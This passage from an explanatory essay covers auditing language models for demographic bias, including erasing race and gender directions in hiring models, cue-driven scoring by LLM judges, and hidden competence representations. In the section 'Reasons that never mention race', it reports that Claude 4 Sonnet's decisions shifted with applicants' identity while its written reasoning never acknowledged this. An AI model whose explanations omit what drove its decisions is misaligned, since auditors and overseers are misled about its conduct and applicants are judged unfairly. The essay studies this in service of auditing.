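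Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using a separate dataset of short scenarios written by a language model. The scenarios came from templates filled in with different demographic details, so qualifications should not have been associated with race or gender. They then moved the hidden states of the résumé prompts to the midpoint along each direction. The gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all.

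The next table shows two possible side effects. Researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, to measure a model's general ability.

| Model | Accepted, short prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
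| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Suppose race and gender each made a difference of 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, and the two effects added up. Accepting every group at the rate for Black women, the most favoured group, would then raise the overall rate by 12 points. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient for some other reason.

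The choice of midpoint may be that reason. Karvonen and Marks calculated it from the short scenarios, and the hidden states for a long résumé with several paragraphs about Meta may have a different midpoint. Moving them all to the scenarios' midpoint would then shift the verdicts for every group. An auditor could check this by recalculating the midpoint from practice résumés.

The fall in the gaps is still good evidence that the edit works. Under realistic prompts the edited models rejected between 13% and 67% of applicants, so the gaps did not shrink simply because the models accepted or rejected almost everyone. The study is weaker evidence about why the gaps fell, because Karvonen and Marks describe no random-direction control, no restoration control and no new probe trained after the edit. Rescaling the directions also removed the guarantee of linear guardedness, so the amount of information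 about race that remained is unknown.

They also did not test whether the edited models could still tell strong résumés from weak ones. The MMLU scores are too coarse to show this. Testing it would have required adding some plainly qualified and plainly unqualified applicants.

### Inferring race from a college

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the applicants' identities and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing, with one of each kind in both Washington, DC, and Atlanta.

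The open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and editing the race and gender directions greatly reduced the gap. The directions came from scenarios that did not mention these colleges, which suggests that the models represented race inferred from a college much as they represented race signalled by a name. A tester who swapped only the applicant's name would have missed this proxy.

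Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. They regard the effect of the edit as their strongest evidence that race was involved. A random-direction control would have strengthened this evidence, as would a comparison between colleges that differ in prestige but not in racial make-up. If the edit did not change the gap in how the model treated applicants from those colleges, it would be more likely that the race direction carried information about race.

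### Reasons that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks also checked the reasoning of models that explained their decisions, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. In conditions with a significant gap, they found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

The researchers looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length. It favoured Black applicants and women by 10 to 11 points in one setting, and its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's identity. None of its reasoning about these résumés acknowledged race or gender.

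In one pair, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", although their résumés were otherwise identical. It judged that Williams's twenty years of experience and engineering degree outweighed a background entirely in government and the military. For Baker, it listed the same strengths but decided that this background and an outdated résumé format might keep him out of the top tier.

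Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but random changes should favour each group about equally, so they can't explain a consistent 10-point gap. At least some of the explanations must have left out a feature that affected the decision.

### Whether a direction works with other prompts

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. According to Karvonen and Marks, the study searched for a set of directions that encoded race-related bias in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. It used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for the parts of a representation that affect a model's behaviour. Erasing the directions it found reduced bias by about half, but the reduction carried over poorly to prompts with a different template.

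In Karvonen and Marks's study, by contrast, transfer from short scenarios to real résumés succeeded. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two studies used different methods and the later one used models several times larger.

An auditor might find a direction for religion using short biographies, then remove it while the model judges moderation prompts. If the model represents religion along a different direction in those prompts, the verdicts would stay the same even if they depended on religion, which could mislead the auditor. The auditor should therefore train the new probe on edited moderation prompts, not on edited biographies.

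### Moving a score and relying on a cue

Language models also grade answers written by other models, and developers use the grades to compare and train those models. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how seven cues that they consider irrelevant to an answer's quality affect the grades. They collected answers to 4,500 questions, made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for every cue, and had seven models score them from 1 to 10.

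For example, one question describes a man lying on soft moss and looking up at the trees, and asks where he is. The answer correctly says he is in a forest. An unfavourable version of the answer adds that only 19% of earlier reviewers had rated it as high quality.

The table shows the average change in the scores that Llama-3.1-8B gave.

| Cue | Unfavourable version | Change, favourable version | Change, unfavourable version |
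|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' opinions | Most reviewers disliked the answer | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | The author is "a known extremist" | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | The claims lack citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Revision | Nobody has reviewed the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Source | The answer comes from GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
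| Tone | Emotional wording | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score in all seven models, from 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 to 0.94 in Qwen3-14B. Some favourable cues also lowered scores. Llama, for example, gave slightly lower scores when a note attributed the answer to an LGBTQ+ advocate, the favourable version of the identity cue.

The grading prompts did not tell the models to ignore any of these cues, so Xu and colleagues had to show in another way that the cues were irrelevant. For six of the seven cues, three people compared 250 pairs of answers, and their average quality ratings hardly differed between the versions. This supports treating the models' response to the cues as excessive, but a grader could still reasonably care whether an answer cites its sources. A rule stating what counts as quality would settle whether the cues are relevant.

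To study the cues inside the models, the researchers compared hidden states with and without each cue, using cases in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points. They then added the difference, a direction for that cue, to the hidden states of ordinary answers. In Llama, adding the direction for negative reviews changed the scores by 3.43 points, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which equals the average change when all scores move the same way. Random directions of the same length changed them by 0.31 points on average. Across six kinds of cue, the cue's direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of random ones.

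A stricter control replaced each cue's direction with another cue's. The other cue's direction had about 40% to 50% of the effect of the correct one, and roughly three to four and a half times the effect of a random direction. Much of the effect therefore isn't specific to the cue. Xu and colleagues interpret the shared part as a set of directions common to different biases, but it may partly represent a low score, since they chose cases in which the score had changed.

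A direction can move a score even if the model barely relies on it. Suppose moving a hidden state one unit along some direction changes the verdict margin by 0.2, and the writer's religion normally shifts the state by only 0.1 units along that direction. A push of 10 units changes the margin by 2, while religion contributes 0.02. The push shows that later layers respond to the direction, but its effect is 100 times religion's ordinary effect. Xu and colleagues chose the strength that moved the scores most without producing too many invalid answers or disturbing the ranking too much, so their figures don't measure how much the cues normally matter.

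They also subtracted each direction from answers that contained the cue. For three unfavourable cues, this removed 52% to 62% of the difference from the original scores, or 45% to 54% on cases they had not used to find the direction. This is closer to erasure, but because the cue had lowered these scores, any change that raises scores in general would bring them closer to the originals, even if the direction had nothing to do with the cue.

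An erasure test would avoid this by editing both versions of each answer and measuring the gap between their scores, because a general rise in scores would not change that gap. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change scores, and say other methods would be needed to establish that the models normally use those directions.

The directions may still help an auditor choose cases. On three unseen sets of questions, a linear predictor based on them had a ranking accuracy of 0.82 at identifying answers that would lose at least a point because of a cue. A language model that read only the text scored about 0.63.

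### Differences that the verdicts do not show

A model might also represent two groups differently while giving them the same verdicts. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They found a direction for competence by comparing hidden states for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for statements by beginners. They scored a person's competence by how far the hidden state lay along that direction.

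The models answered questions about 20 occupations from users who mentioned their gender, race, income or other details. Fuentes and Mueller compared the competence scores with the reading level of the answers, assuming that a model uses more complex language when it identifies the user as an expert. Adding the competence direction to the hidden states raised the reading level.

Competence scores varied between groups more than reading levels did. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to users who said they were white or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian, but reading level changed little with race. Income affected both measures. Mentioning a relevant occupation generally reduced the differences, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

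The evidence for hidden differences by race and gender is uncertain. Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences by race or gender in the caption to their main results, though this may refer only to reading levels. They also tested the models on hiring decisions, using the 111 résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Their main text describes internal differences between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant differences in competence scores or hiring rates.

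In the hiring task, subtracting the competence direction from Llama-3-8B's hidden states cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But in the unedited model, rejected applicants had slightly higher competence scores on average than accepted ones. The direction could therefore influence the model's decisions, even though low competence scores did not account for its rejections.

If an audit finds that a model represents groups differently but finds no difference in verdicts, the model may not be using the internal difference, or may be using it too weakly to change the verdicts in the sample. Llama-3-8B accepted about 95% of applicants, so many were probably far from rejection. Gemma-2-2B accepted about half, and its hiring rate for each combination of race and gender was uncertain by about 9 points either way. Comparing the same résumé under different names would give a more precise estimate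 of any gap between groups.

An auditor who sees no gap in verdicts should therefore also compare margins and repeat the test with the platform's full instructions. Fuentes and Mueller's hiring prompts were short, like those with which Karvonen and Marks found little bias. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found hints that models with more race- and gender-related features influencing their decisions in simple tests showed larger gaps in realistic ones, but they had too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

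Competence is also a feature an employer is supposed to weigh. If a model's estimate of competence depends on race, race can affect the verdict through a relevant feature. In the harassment case, the model might represent the same reply as more threatening when the writer belongs to faith A. This is another reason not to take the labels for conditional erasure from the model under test. Editing an early layer may also help, because it removes religion before the model uses it to judge the threat.

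### Criminal records and biographies

Researchers removed protected features from data before they removed them from language models. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be re-arrested within two years of release. Courts use such predictions when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. Johndrow and Lum used each defendant's age, sex, number of adult offences and three counts of juvenile offences.

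All six variables were associated with race. Predictions therefore differed greatly between racial groups even when the model did not receive the defendant's race.

Their solution was to replace each number with one that has the same rank in the whole population as the original has within the defendant's racial group:

*x′* = *F*⁻¹(*F_z*(*x*))

Here *F_z*(*x*) is the share of people in group *z* whose value is *x* or lower, and *F*⁻¹ gives the value at the same percentile among all defendants. Variables that reveal nothing about race separately can reveal it together, so Johndrow and Lum adjusted them one at a time, accounting for those already adjusted. Predictions from the adjusted data were nearly identical across racial groups, and accuracy fell only slightly.

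This method edits a model's input, but it raises the same question as overall erasure. Suppose a man and a woman each have five earlier offences, which puts him at the 60th percentile of his racial group and her at the 80th percentile of hers. If those percentiles correspond to four and seven offences in the whole population, the model receives a four for him and a seven for her. Under a rule that requires the court to weigh earlier offences, this treats like cases differently.

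Johndrow and Lum defend adjusting the records by arguing that the same number of arrests could reflect different amounts of offending. They cite research finding that police disproportionately stop and search African Americans, and arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of white users even though the two groups use drugs at similar rates. Whether to adjust the records depends on how well arrests measure offending in each group, which erasure can't determine.

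The later experiments used INLP and LEACE to remove gender from biographies. Researchers knew each person's real occupation, so they could check the classifier's predictions against it. A ruling on a borderline harassment case can't be checked this way because it has no undisputed answer. The classifiers in those experiments were also simple, with no later layers that could recover gender after the edit.

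### How far the results apply to written rules

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases Towards Better Alignment with Experts* (Santosh et al., 2022) used adversarial training to discourage a model from relying on information that helped predict the court's decisions but was legally irrelevant. The resulting model's reasons for its predictions agreed better with those of legal experts. The aim was to train a better model, whereas an audit tests an existing one. A model can also predict a court's past decisions accurately by reproducing the court's mistakes, so accuracy alone wouldn't show that it follows the law.

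The models in the hiring and grading studies do make decisions, but they receive little instruction on how to decide. Karvonen and Marks told the models not to consider race or gender, and acknowledge that they generally gave no detailed job description. The strict grading prompt in Xu and colleagues' study reserved scores of 7 or more for "truly exceptional answers" without defining them. A tester working from such instructions has no list of relevant features to protect during erasure and no standard for deciding which cases are borderline under the rule. A harassment policy that mentions threats, repeated contact and requests to stop provides both.

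These studies are more useful as evidence about how models work. An auditor of a moderation model should expect similar problems with realistic prompts and incomplete explanations.

The size and direction of the gaps are less likely to carry over. The hiring models favoured Black applicants and women, but that doesn't help predict which religion a moderation model would favour. Harassment reports also involve at least two people, unlike résumés, which describe one. A direction for religion found in résumés might represent the religion of anyone the text mentions. Erasing it from a harassment report could then remove the target's religion as well as the writer's, even though the target's religion can be relevant under a hate-speech policy.
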